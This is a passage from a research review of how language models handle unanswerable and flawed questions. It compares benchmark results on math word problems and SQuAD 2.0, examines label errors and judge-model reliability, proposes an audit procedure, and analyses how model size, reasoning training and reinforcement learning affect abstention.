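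Little of the failure on flawed problems comes from models being unable to solve the originals. When Ma and colleagues counted only the flawed problems whose originals a model could reliably solve, GPT-4o's score rose from 60.7 to 62.4 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 21.8 to 23.9. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a specialised mathematics model, solved more of the originals than GPT-4o but scored less than half as high on the flawed versions.

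DeepSeek R1's score of 81.5 seems to conflict with its result on ReliableMath, where it never abstained in its final answers under the ordinary prompt. Scoring probably explains much of the difference. Ma and colleagues' judge checks for an explanation of the flaw, whereas the ReliableMath figure counts only final answers of "unsolvable" or "I don't know". The types of flaw also differ. A calculation that ends with −200 dollars shows that something is wrong, but a missing price produces no such sign.

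Some of the labels are also debatable. The altered conditions about Zaid's salary determine exactly one number, −200, and a person can overspend by 200 dollars. A model that gives that number and points out the debt has answered sensibly. In addition, DeepSeek's R1 wrote the flawed versions and its V3 graded the replies, but both models also took the test. People checked the problems, but V3 could still have given higher grades to replies written in a particular style.

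### School problems and how pupils solve them

Research on mathematics teaching allows a comparison with people. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave 287 school problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The only instruction was "You're solving a mathematical word problem", which neither permits nor discourages abstention. Each model tried each problem five times, and a person classified all 7,175 replies.

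Most of the problems were standard, and o3 solved all 213 of these on every attempt. Another 27 were what Strohmaier and colleagues call non-sensical, with missing information or an impossible context. In the best known, the task is to find the age of a ship's captain, given that there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. Overall, the models declined to answer the non-sensical problems about a third of the time. A model that solved every standard problem, as o3 did, and declined at that rate would have a drop of about 67 percentage points.

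Some other replies included a comment about something odd. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote that having −3 peaches was unusual and then carried on with the calculation. In 24% of its replies to non-sensical problems, GPT-5 changed the problem or stated an assumption to make it solvable, which Strohmaier and colleagues accept as a good response. However, o3 simply calculated an answer 29% of the time. GPT-5 was hardly better than o3 on the 39 classic trick problems from teaching research, with 80.0% acceptable answers against 79.5%.

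Children make similar mistakes. In the original 1980 study of the captain problem, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the numbers, for instance by adding 26 and 10 to get 36. A careful solver pictures the situation before deciding what to calculate, but many pupils go straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation. They may know that the result is absurd but believe that a mathematics lesson requires a numerical answer.

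Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models have perfected this shortcut, because they generate likely text without building a picture of the situation. The errors are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The models did well on many problems that require some thought about the situation, such as how many 1-metre planks can be cut from four 2.5-metre planks. The answer is eight, not ten, because two half-metre offcuts don't make a 1-metre plank. o3 took the real-world context into account in 85% of its replies to problems of this type, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

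The comparison with pupils is also indirect, because no pupils took the same test. The models usually declined captain-type problems, where the question clearly has nothing to do with the numbers, and failed more often on subtler ones. The captain problem is famous, so the models may have learned the right response to it from their training text.

A later study, *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), also found that models tend to use whatever numbers they receive. It added an unsupported claim to the question in GSM8K problems. When the claim supplied no usable value, a model might reply that the problem lacked the necessary information, but when it supplied one, the same model used it without question. The problem is answerable for anyone who accepts the claim, as people normally do in conversation, so this isn't a failure on an unanswerable question, but it shows that a model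 that detects a missing number won't necessarily detect a doubtful one.

### Flawed research-level problems

In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the newest models in these studies a much harder test. They asked mathematicians and students to write new problems and rejected some because they had contradictory conditions, missing assumptions or no unique answer. They kept 99 of the rejected problems to test whether models notice such flaws. Unlike the edited problems in other benchmarks, these contain accidental mistakes.

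Each model tried every problem three times. The table gives its average success rate on the flawed problems and the share of them whose flaw it identified at least once. The last two columns show its average accuracy on two sets of sound problems: SOOHAK-Mini, which ranges from school olympiads to early graduate work, and the harder Challenge set.

| Model (2026 test) | Flaw identified, average | Flaw identified at least once | Mini solved | Challenge solved |
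|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 63.1% | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% | 61.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 72.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 71.7% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.1% | 55.6% | 67.1% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 47.5% | 70.7% | 18.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.4% | 66.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6% | 35.4% | 40.9% | 5.7% |
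| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 51.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% | 56.2% | 8.0% |

No model reached an average of 50%. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closest, but the test had only 99 problems, so its 6-point lead over gpt-oss-120b could be due to chance. Chance could not explain Qwen3-235B's very low score. Smaller Qwen3 models did better, and the 32B version identified 28.3% of the flaws at least once in three attempts, though this is still below every model in the table except Qwen3-235B. Cut-off replies explain little of Qwen3-235B's failure, because a length limit five times as long raised the share of flaws it identified from 5.1% to only 9.1%.

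These results don't give one figure for the drop, because the flawed problems have no sound versions to compare them with. GPT-5 scores 29 points lower on the flawed problems than on SOOHAK-Mini, but 17 points higher than on the Challenge set. SOOHAK's strict scoring would also make any drop look larger.

The types of flaw are the same as in school word problems, but detecting them can take far more mathematics. One answerable problem in SOOHAK-Mini gives two conditions on a polynomial f, f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30, and asks for f(1). The only solution is f(x) = 5x + 5, so f(1) = 10. If a writer had left out the first condition, f(x) = −5x − 7.5 would also work, and f(1) could be either 10 or −12.5. The wording would still look complete, so the solver would have to find both solutions to realise that the answer wasn't unique, whereas a reader can see that a problem about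 a sandwich lacks a price without difficult algebra.

A low score on SOOHAK's flawed problems can therefore reflect weak mathematics as well as a failure to check whether the question has an answer. But weak mathematics can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B solved more of SOOHAK-Mini than either Claude model and yet identified about a tenth as many flaws.

### Where the order of the models changes

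No model family leads on all of these tests, and several pairs change places or go from level to far apart.

| Models compared | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o | TreeCut, depth 8: 77% and 39% | TreeCut, depth 2: 58% and 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | TreeCut, depth 8: 16% and 7% | Unreasonable Math Problems: 21.8 and 42.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama and GPT-4o | Unreasonable Math Problems: 63.0 (8B) and 60.7 | UMWP, 2026: 18% (70B) and 41% |
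| Claude and GPT | UMWP, 2026: 42% (Sonnet 4.5) and 41% (GPT-4o) | SOOHAK: 26.6% (Opus 4.5) and 43.1% (GPT-5) |

The difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o is the easiest to interpret because the prompt, generator and scoring were the same for both. GPT-4o failed to detect the missing link more often as the chain grew longer. o3-mini followed long chains well but was more likely to assume equal prices in the shortest problems. Testing at a single depth would have given a misleading picture of which model was better.

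The smaller Llama and Qwen models differ less clearly. Llama 3.1 8B's lead on TreeCut is barely larger than chance would produce, and both models abstained almost as often on the answerable problems as on the unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5 7B's lead on Unreasonable Math Problems is much larger, and is probably partly due to the impossible conditions that make up most of that benchmark. Among the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B is clearly ahead of Qwen2.5 72B on TreeCut at both depths in the table.

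Scoring may explain the contrast between R1-Distill-Llama and GPT-4o. On UMWP, a reply that discussed the missing information but then gave a number as its boxed answer counted as a failure, whereas on Unreasonable Math Problems the judge could give full or partial credit for the discussion. This difference in scoring matters most for models that detect missing information in their working and answer anyway, as Gu and colleagues observed. The two studies also used versions of different sizes, so scoring may not be the only cause.

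Claude's results also show that success in reading comprehension doesn't guarantee success in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 abstained on more of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions than any other model in its comparison, while the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 ranked tenth of eleven on SOOHAK's flawed problems. This may be partly because Opus 4.5 was also worse than most of the other models at solving the sound problems.

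Results vary just as much within the Qwen family. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, scored 60.5 on Unreasonable Math Problems, almost the same as GPT-4o and more than twice the score of Qwen2.5-Math 7B. All the models compared here date from early 2026 or before, so later models may have smaller drops or rank differently.

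## Checking whether the counted failures are real

A test can count a good answer as unsupported. A question labeled unanswerable may have an answer, or the model may have filled a gap with an assumption that most people would make. Both errors make the drop look larger than it is. They matter most for the best models, which fail so rarely that these errors can account for much of their counted failures.

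### When the label is wrong

Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7% had answers. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. They drew it from the public validation set, which also supplied the questions for SAGE-QA. At a rate of 7%, about 350 of SAGE-QA's 5,010 unanswerable questions would have answers. Wrong labels could then explain at most 14% of the 2,558 answers Llama 3 8B gave to the unanswerable questions. They could explain up to 82% of Claude Opus 4.6's 426 answers, if it answered every mislabelled question.

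A later human check found more faults. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave leading models of the time 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions, some answerable and some not, and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 86 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to 4 others. The average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 on the original 250 questions (22%) to 9.9 on the remaining 164 (6%).

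Many of the removed questions were too open-ended to have a complete list of right answers. Others came from careless attempts to make a question unanswerable, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" But a badly written question can still be unanswerable. The sensible reply to this one is that it makes no sense, so a model that invents a figure has still failed. Removing such questions can therefore exclude real failures from the count as well as false ones.

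The amount of label noise depends on how researchers make the questions. *AGent* (2023) describes a program that generates unanswerable questions. A hand check of 100 questions from each of two datasets found only 1 answerable question in one and 2 in the other. A separate risk is that models may know the answers from memory, which is why Kirichenko and colleagues left out a version of Natural Questions.

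Word problems have label errors too. Tong and colleagues used a model to filter their training problems and compared its decisions with expert labels on 556 candidates. The experts agreed on 94.4% of the problems the filter passed as unanswerable, so nearly 6% had the wrong label.

### A judge model's verdict on SQuAD 2.0

Sekharan and colleagues rechecked the answers that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Their judge model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, saw the passage, the question and the answer, but not the label. They instructed it to decide first whether the passage answered the question, and then to score the answer from 0 to 1 for support and completeness. They counted an answer as accepted if it scored at least 0.95.

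| November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions labelled unanswerable | 426 (8.5%) | 564 (11.3%) |
| Judge accepted | 385 | 517 |
| Judge did not accept | 41 (0.8%) | 47 (0.9%) |

If the judge is right, both models gave unsupported answers to about 1% of these questions, instead of 9% and 11%. Even 1% may be too high, because an incomplete answer could also fall below the threshold. Only 20 of Claude's answers and 12 of Gemini's scored below 0.2.

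Accepting the judge's verdict would also reverse the sign of the drop, so both models would do better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The judge accepted about 95% of the answers to answerable questions that had failed only because they didn't match a reference word for word. Counting these as correct brings both models' accuracy on answerable questions to 95.9%. If SQuAD's labels stand, the drop is then 4.4 points for Claude and 7.1 for Gemini. If the "unanswerable" questions whose answers the judge accepted are instead counted as answerable and correctly answered, the drops become −3.0 and −2.7 points.

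That calculation still overstates Claude's performance, because rechecking only the failures can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the judge is right about Gemini's answers, at least 517 of the 5,010 questions, or 10%, have an answer in the passage. This is more than Rajpurkar and colleagues' 7%, but within the margin of error of their sample. Claude answered only 426 of the 5,010, so it must have abstained on at least 91 questions it should have answered. SAGE-QA counts those abstentions as correct.

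### Why the judge could be wrong

Sekharan and colleagues used a single judge and don't treat the judge's acceptance as proof that a label is wrong. No person made the final decision on the cases. The main danger is that the judge interprets questions as loosely as the models it is checking.

An example from Vendrow and colleagues shows how this could happen. In the passage, contractors get buried utility lines marked before digging a foundation, which makes damage to the lines less likely. The question is what digging a foundation prevents damage to. Digging could cause damage rather than prevent it, so the passage gives no answer. Yet 20 of the 24 models in their study replied "utility lines" or listed the utilities. A judge that made the same mistake would find those words in the passage and accept the answer.

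*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of error in multiple-choice tests. Judge models marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have chosen it themselves, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judges.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With r = 0.21, the result never exceeds 4.8, however many judges vote.

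SAGE-QA's own figures also give some reason for caution. The judge accepted 90% of Claude's answers to questions labelled unanswerable and 95% of its non-matching answers to answerable questions, so the acceptance rate differed little between the two labels. Claude may rarely answer a question labelled unanswerable unless the label is wrong, but a judge that accepted almost any answer taken from the passage would produce the same figures.

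Researchers could help separate these explanations by testing the judge on answers known to be wrong. SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers recorded plausible wrong answers to its unanswerable questions, such as "Bald Eagle Protection Act". People would first remove any questions that turned out to be answerable, then give the judge a few hundred of the remaining wrong answers. If the judge accepted many of them, researchers could put little trust in its verdict on Claude and Gemini.

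Human readers would still have to settle whether the counted failures are real. Two people could read a random 200 of the 426 questions that Claude answered, mixed with questions labelled answerable. They would decide from the passage alone whether each question had an answer before seeing Claude's reply. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) argues that checking a proposed answer is a very different task from labelling independently. For example, a reader who has just seen the answer "utility lines" may not notice that the question is about digging.

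Having readers check a sample of 200 of the 426 counted failures would take a few days and would give the share that are real to within about 5 points. Because Claude answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, its overall rate of unsupported answers would then be known to within half a point. For instance, if the readers upheld half of the failures, the rate would be about 4%.

### Filling a gap with an ordinary assumption

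A more basic objection to the measured drop on word problems is that no problem states everything a solver needs. Readers assume that a week has seven days and that a shop won't sell half a pencil, and a model that refused to make such assumptions would be useless. Some answers counted as unsupported may rely only on assumptions that ordinary conversation requires.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which deals with translating mathematics problems into formal language, offers a useful rule for identifying added conditions. An assumption is an added condition if it restricts the problem's objects more than the problem does, such as by requiring x to be greater than 0 when the problem also allows 0, but not if it only puts the problem in the standard setting of its subject.

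| Problem | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pens at 3 dollars and pencils at 2 dollars cost exactly 7 dollars in total | Both come in whole numbers | Reasonable, and it leaves one answer |
| Steve eats 6 tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend. A vine gives 3 a week. How many vines does he need? | He grows them only for himself | Defensible, but so is the opposite |
| The sandwich problem without its egg sentence | An egg costs 8 dollars | Invented |

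Vendrow and colleagues list the GSM8K problem about tomato vines as ambiguous. Steve needs 14 vines if he feeds only himself and 21 if he also feeds his girlfriend. The official answer is 21, so a model can get credit for guessing what the writer meant even on a test of "answerable" problems.

When the rule doesn't settle a case, researchers can ask several people to solve the problem without seeing any model's reply. If nearly all of them make the same assumption, the problem is answerable in practice and its label should change. If they make different assumptions, as they might in the problem about Steve's girlfriend, a good reply should mention both readings. If they say they need another number, a model that supplied one made it up.

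By this test, the objection is weak for TreeCut, since no convention sets the price of an egg. It is stronger for Unreasonable Math Problems, where some labels, such as the one for Zaid's salary, are debatable.

Whether the model states its assumption also matters. If it writes "assuming an egg costs 8 dollars" rather than just "11 dollars", the user can see the invented price and correct it. Tong and colleagues' training penalizes silent inventions (−1) more than stated assumptions (−0.3). But a stated assumption can still be unreasonable, as when o3-mini stated its mistaken assumption about equal prices in Ouyang's test. An unstated assumption can also be harmless, such as that a week has seven days. An audit should therefore record separately whether an assumption was reasonable and whether the model stated it.

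Auditors can also easily miss a model's unstated assumption when it restores the original answer. *RealFin* (2026) removes a necessary premise from multiple-choice finance questions, making "None of the above" the right choice. Models often pick a specific option anyway, apparently by assuming a default value for what is missing. An auditor who has seen the original question may recognise the answer and accept it without noticing that the shortened question no longer supports it.

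### A parallel case: GSM-Symbolic

An audit of a related test shows how much ambiguous items can affect results. The test comes from Apple's 2024 GSM-Symbolic study, which added an irrelevant statement to school word problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the study interpreted such drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Each altered problem still had one correct answer, so the result doesn't measure the drop on unanswerable questions, but it raises the same doubt about whether the replies marked wrong were really wrong.

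Apple had not released the altered problems, so a rerun in March 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new irrelevant statements, which gave 945 usable problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted them. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as sharply as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 also checked each added statement and classified only 117 as irrelevant. One of these was that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't affect a count of children. One it rejected was that three of a player's baskets were found on review to be worth two points instead of three, which a sensible solver might well use. On the 117 problems with irrelevant statements, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no drop.

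Most of the original effect may therefore have come from models making reasonable use of information labelled irrelevant in the test. But the rerun isn't conclusive, because models did the filtering. A model may label a statement ambiguous because it would be likely to use that statement itself, in which case the filter also removes the statements that best expose the weakness. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the checking, it kept 36% of the problems rather than 12%, and the two filters often gave different results. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either filter, which makes the result more convincing, but people would need to read a sample of the rejected problems to rule out a shared bias.

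### An audit procedure

The following steps would suit either a reading test or a set of word problems.

1. **Choose the sample before reading any replies.** For each model, take about 200 random answers to questions labelled unanswerable and 200 abstentions on such questions, or all of them if there are fewer. A sample of 200 gives any share to within 7 points, and 100 to within 10. *MisleadQA* (2026) fixed its audit sample of 150 items in advance and divided it among the test's sources. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected only questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, and acknowledges that the overall error rate therefore remains unknown.
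2. **Practise on separate examples.** When Asai and Choi sorted unanswerable questions by cause, annotators agreed on roughly 70% at first. After they had discussed the common confusions, agreement on new questions rose above 90%.
3. **Read the question blind.** Two people decide independently whether the question has an answer. They see the passage or problem, but not the label, the model's name, its reply or the original version of the question.
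4. **Read the reply.** The same people then record whether the answer is supported, rests on a reasonable assumption, rests on an invented one or responds to a faulty question. They should look up anything the reply claims to quote. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* found replies that attributed a made-up figure to the passage when it appeared only in the question.
5. **Settle disagreements with a third reader,** and publish the rate of agreement before this step.
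6. **Report the drop before and after the audit,** separately for each model.

For the last step, let A be the number of abstentions on questions labelled unanswerable and F the number of answers. If the readers find that a share t of the abstentions and a share s of the answers belong to questions that are answerable after all, then

corrected recall = A(1 − t) ÷ [A(1 − t) + F(1 − s)].

Questions wrongly labeled unanswerable move to the answerable set, where abstentions on them count as false abstentions. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 answerable questions correctly, abstains on 900 of 1,000 questions labeled unanswerable, and answers the other 100. The readers find that 60 of those 100 answers are correct answers to answerable questions, and that 27 of the 900 abstentions were also on answerable questions.

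| Invented model | Answerable accuracy | Abstention recall | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| After checking only the answers | 95.3% | 95.7% | −0.5 |
| After checking the abstentions too | 92.9% | 95.6% | −2.7 |

Checking the abstentions hardly changes recall but lowers accuracy by more than two points, because it reveals 27 questions the model should have answered.

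## What model size, reasoning training and grading do to the drop

Label errors can't explain most of the drop on problems like Ouyang's. Part of it may come from how large developers make a model, whether they train it to write long working before it answers, and whether they grade it on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Size has the least consistent effect. Reasoning training lowered abstention in most comparisons from 2025 and 2026, probably because it usually rewards correct answers to questions that can all be answered.

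### Larger models

The widest comparison by size comes from AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets. Llama 3.1's average abstention recall was 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. The largest model is 50 times the size of the smallest, but its recall was only 2 points higher. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 74%, 4 points higher than the smallest model's.

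Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that abstention doesn't improve with size, but the Tülu 3 models are an exception in their results. These models start from the same Llama 3.1 base models but go through a different training recipe. The 70B version had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the 8B version. The effect of size therefore depends on how the base model is then trained, and also on the test, as Ouyang's results for TreeCut show.

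| Models, smaller to larger | Test | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | AbstentionBench, average | 66%, 64%, 68% |
| Tülu 3: 8B, 70B | AbstentionBench, average | 51%, 66% |
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B | TreeCut, depth 2 | 21%, 78% |
| Qwen2.5: 7B, 72B | TreeCut, depth 2 | 15%, 39% |

AbstentionBench's average over 20 datasets can hide opposite effects. More accurate models abstained more on GSM8K-Abstain but less on FreshQA, which asks about facts that may have changed since a model's training. Many of the benchmark's other questions need no calculation. One asks who the most innovative contemporary inventor is, and a large model has no obvious advantage in recognising that the answer is a matter of opinion.

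In TreeCut, by contrast, small models often lose track of the chain of prices before they find the missing information. Larger models may also follow the prompt's instruction to reply "unknown" more reliably. Size therefore seems to help most when the gap is hard to find and the prompt includes an instruction to report it. On GSM8K-Abstain, where the gaps are obvious, Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on 91% of the unanswerable problems, so larger models had little room to improve.

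In most other studies, the larger model in a family also does better. In Nguyen and colleagues' baseline results, the rate of unsupported answers was 38.0% for Qwen's 4B model and 12.7% for its 9B model. The larger model also did better in the Llama, Phi and Gemma families, but Ministral's rate rose from 25.2% at 3B to 38.0% at 14B. These rates don't measure false abstention. Qwen's 9B model abstained on a third of SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions, so some of its advantage probably comes from a general tendency to abstain.

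*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that larger reasoning models tended to be better at abstaining. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests models on questions about a robot's surroundings, recall rose with model size within two Qwen families, but size predicted recall poorly across different families. *Abstain-R1* found that larger models were not consistently better, and its own 3B model, trained to abstain, was competitive with much larger ones.

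### Reasoning models and the versions they came from

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, each with the chat model it was fine-tuned from, so the models in each pair had the same size and original training. The fine-tuning used examples of long step-by-step reasoning.

| Model (2025 test) | Accuracy | Abstention recall | Approximate drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% | 12 |
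| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% | 4 |
| s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% | 37 |

The drops are approximate because some datasets have no reference answers and so don't count toward accuracy. In the two pairs, reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 and 5 points and lowered recall by 20 and 28. The "24%" in the paper's summary is the average of the two falls in recall, so it is in percentage points. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the figure is based on only these two pairs.

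These averages cover all of AbstentionBench's datasets, including questions about opinions, false premises and future events, so Kirichenko and colleagues looked separately at the four mathematics and science sets: GSM8K-Abstain, UMWP, and versions of the MMLU mathematics and GPQA science tests with the context deleted. The reasoning models abstained less there too, even though reasoning training is meant to improve performance in these subjects. Llama 3.3 70B already solved more than 97% of the answerable problems in GSM8K-Abstain and UMWP, and its reasoning version did slightly worse. On ordinary word problems, then, the training reduced abstention without improving accuracy.

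The method may exaggerate the effect. When a reasoning model finished its working or reached the limit of 4,000 tokens, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer" before its reply. That heading may encourage a definite answer, and the ordinary models replied without it.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with different problems and a different judge. The researchers deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, and people then discarded any that were still solvable. The researchers also kept the complete versions and measured the length of every reply, including the working.

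| Model (2025 test) | Abstention recall | Tokens on incomplete problems | Tokens on complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 |
| s1.1 32B | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |

The first three models derive from Qwen2.5 32B. s1.1's recall was 28 points lower than the ordinary version's, the same difference as in AbstentionBench. The reasoning models in the table also wrote two to five times as much when a number was missing, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less. Fan and colleagues call this "MiP-Overthinking" (MiP stands for missing premise). In their most extreme example, DeepSeek R1 was asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, and it wrote thousands of tokens before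 answering 2.

OpenAI's o1 was an exception, with the highest recall in the table even though it also wrote more than twice as much on incomplete problems. Long working therefore doesn't always lead to an unsupported answer. In AbstentionBench, o1's recall was 66%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B's and 3 points below GPT-4o's. OpenAI hasn't released a version of o1 without the reasoning training, so outsiders can't make the paired comparison. Something in o1's training may have preserved abstention, or its starting model may have been better at abstaining.

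### The effect of longer working

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the length of the working while keeping the model the same. They interrupted s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more working, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its recall fell on UMWP and did not improve on GSM8K-Abstain. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar trade-off on the science and MMLU mathematics questions. On the two sets of word problems, the model usually stopped well before the limit, so raising the limit made little difference.

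These results suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up the missing information. But a model interrupted while reasoning might also abstain because it hasn't reached an answer yet, without having noticed that information is missing.

Newer and more capable models give mixed results. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to medium to high changed its recall on the science questions from 63% to 78% and then to 60%, while its recall on GSM8K-Abstain stayed at 95–96%. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a clearer effect when it gave models instructions for a robot, including some the robot couldn't sensibly carry out. GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. However, inventing a workaround for a robot is a different task from calculating a missing price, so this is only indirect evidence about word problems.

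Length limits can also make reasoning models look worse than they are. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 150 deliberately misleading prompts, 50 of them unanswerable. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and instructions on when to abstain, GPT-4o handled 98% of the unanswerable prompts correctly and DeepSeek R1 only 20%. Without the limit, R1 and o3-mini at its high setting did better than GPT-4o on average across all five types of prompt, so some of their failures under the limit were evidently unfinished replies. With the limit but no instructions, GPT-4o abstained on 42% of the unanswerable prompts and R1 on none.

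### A 2026 replication, and results that point the other way

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. It tested them on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes GSM8K problems with one quantity removed. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was.

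Permission to abstain didn't remove the effect of reasoning training. Every reasoning model still did worse on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones, while the ordinary versions, taken together, did better on the unanswerable ones. The two groups differed by 1.67 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 1.54 to 1.80), where zero means no difference.

Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the wider gap to reasoning training, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect. The gap would also widen if the training improved only the answers to answerable questions. Developers may have changed other parts of the training process between the two versions of a model. The 10,000-token limit could also have cut off more replies to unanswerable questions, because the reasoning models tended to write longer working for those.

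The same study tested people on 24 of the questions and analysed responses from 83 participants. The participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, but on mathematics they were better at recognising answerable ones, so people can show a drop too. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants. However, the participants had an easier task, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to write their own replies.

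Reasoning models did better in two of the earlier word-problem results. R1-Distill-Llama 8B scored far higher than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on Unreasonable Math Problems, and DeepSeek R1 abstained more often than DeepSeek V3 on ReliableMath when the prompt allowed abstention. Careful calculation can expose most of the flaws in Unreasonable Math Problems, and its judge gave credit for explaining them. So reasoning training may make a model better at finding some flaws but less likely to abstain unprompted.

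### How training can discourage abstention

The Tülu developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could see at which stages abstention changed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two replies. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it produces its own replies and gets a reward when a program confirms they are correct.

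| Training completed | Tülu 8B: accuracy / recall | Tülu 70B: accuracy / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% / 44% | 50% / 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% / 43% | 70% / 57% |
| Preference training | 74% / 53% | 79% / 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% / 51% | 79% / 66% |

Reinforcement learning lowered average recall by only 1 or 2 points. On questions whose context lacks a key detail, which matter more for word problems, the trained 8B model abstained less than the base model. Its abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples included too few such questions. The average gains may be overstated, because Tülu's training data included questions from CoCoNot, a dataset that AbstentionBench also uses for testing.

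A model can pick up the problem by imitating a few examples. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on only 50 of DeepSeek R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). On GSM8K problems, the model then wrote much longer replies and abstained less when a number was missing. But R1 abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all the examples probably showed it failing to abstain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning to write long working would reduce abstention even if the examples ended in abstentions.

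Reinforcement learning caused a much larger drop in Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, all answerable, and refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases, a loss they call the "hallucination tax".

The researchers made a dataset called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) to test whether a different mix of problems would prevent the drop. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems by deleting or blurring a condition, adding an impossible one, or changing or removing the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that 87% were properly unanswerable. The team tested on 246 problems that people had verified.

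In one example, someone writes the consecutive integers from 1 upwards on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers whose average is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7, because the list must run from 1 to 69. An altered version doesn't say that the list starts at 1, so the list could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model given the altered version assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. After training that included SUM problems, the same model noted that many combinations were possible and replied "I don't know."

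The next table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a version in which SUM problems replaced 10% of the training set.

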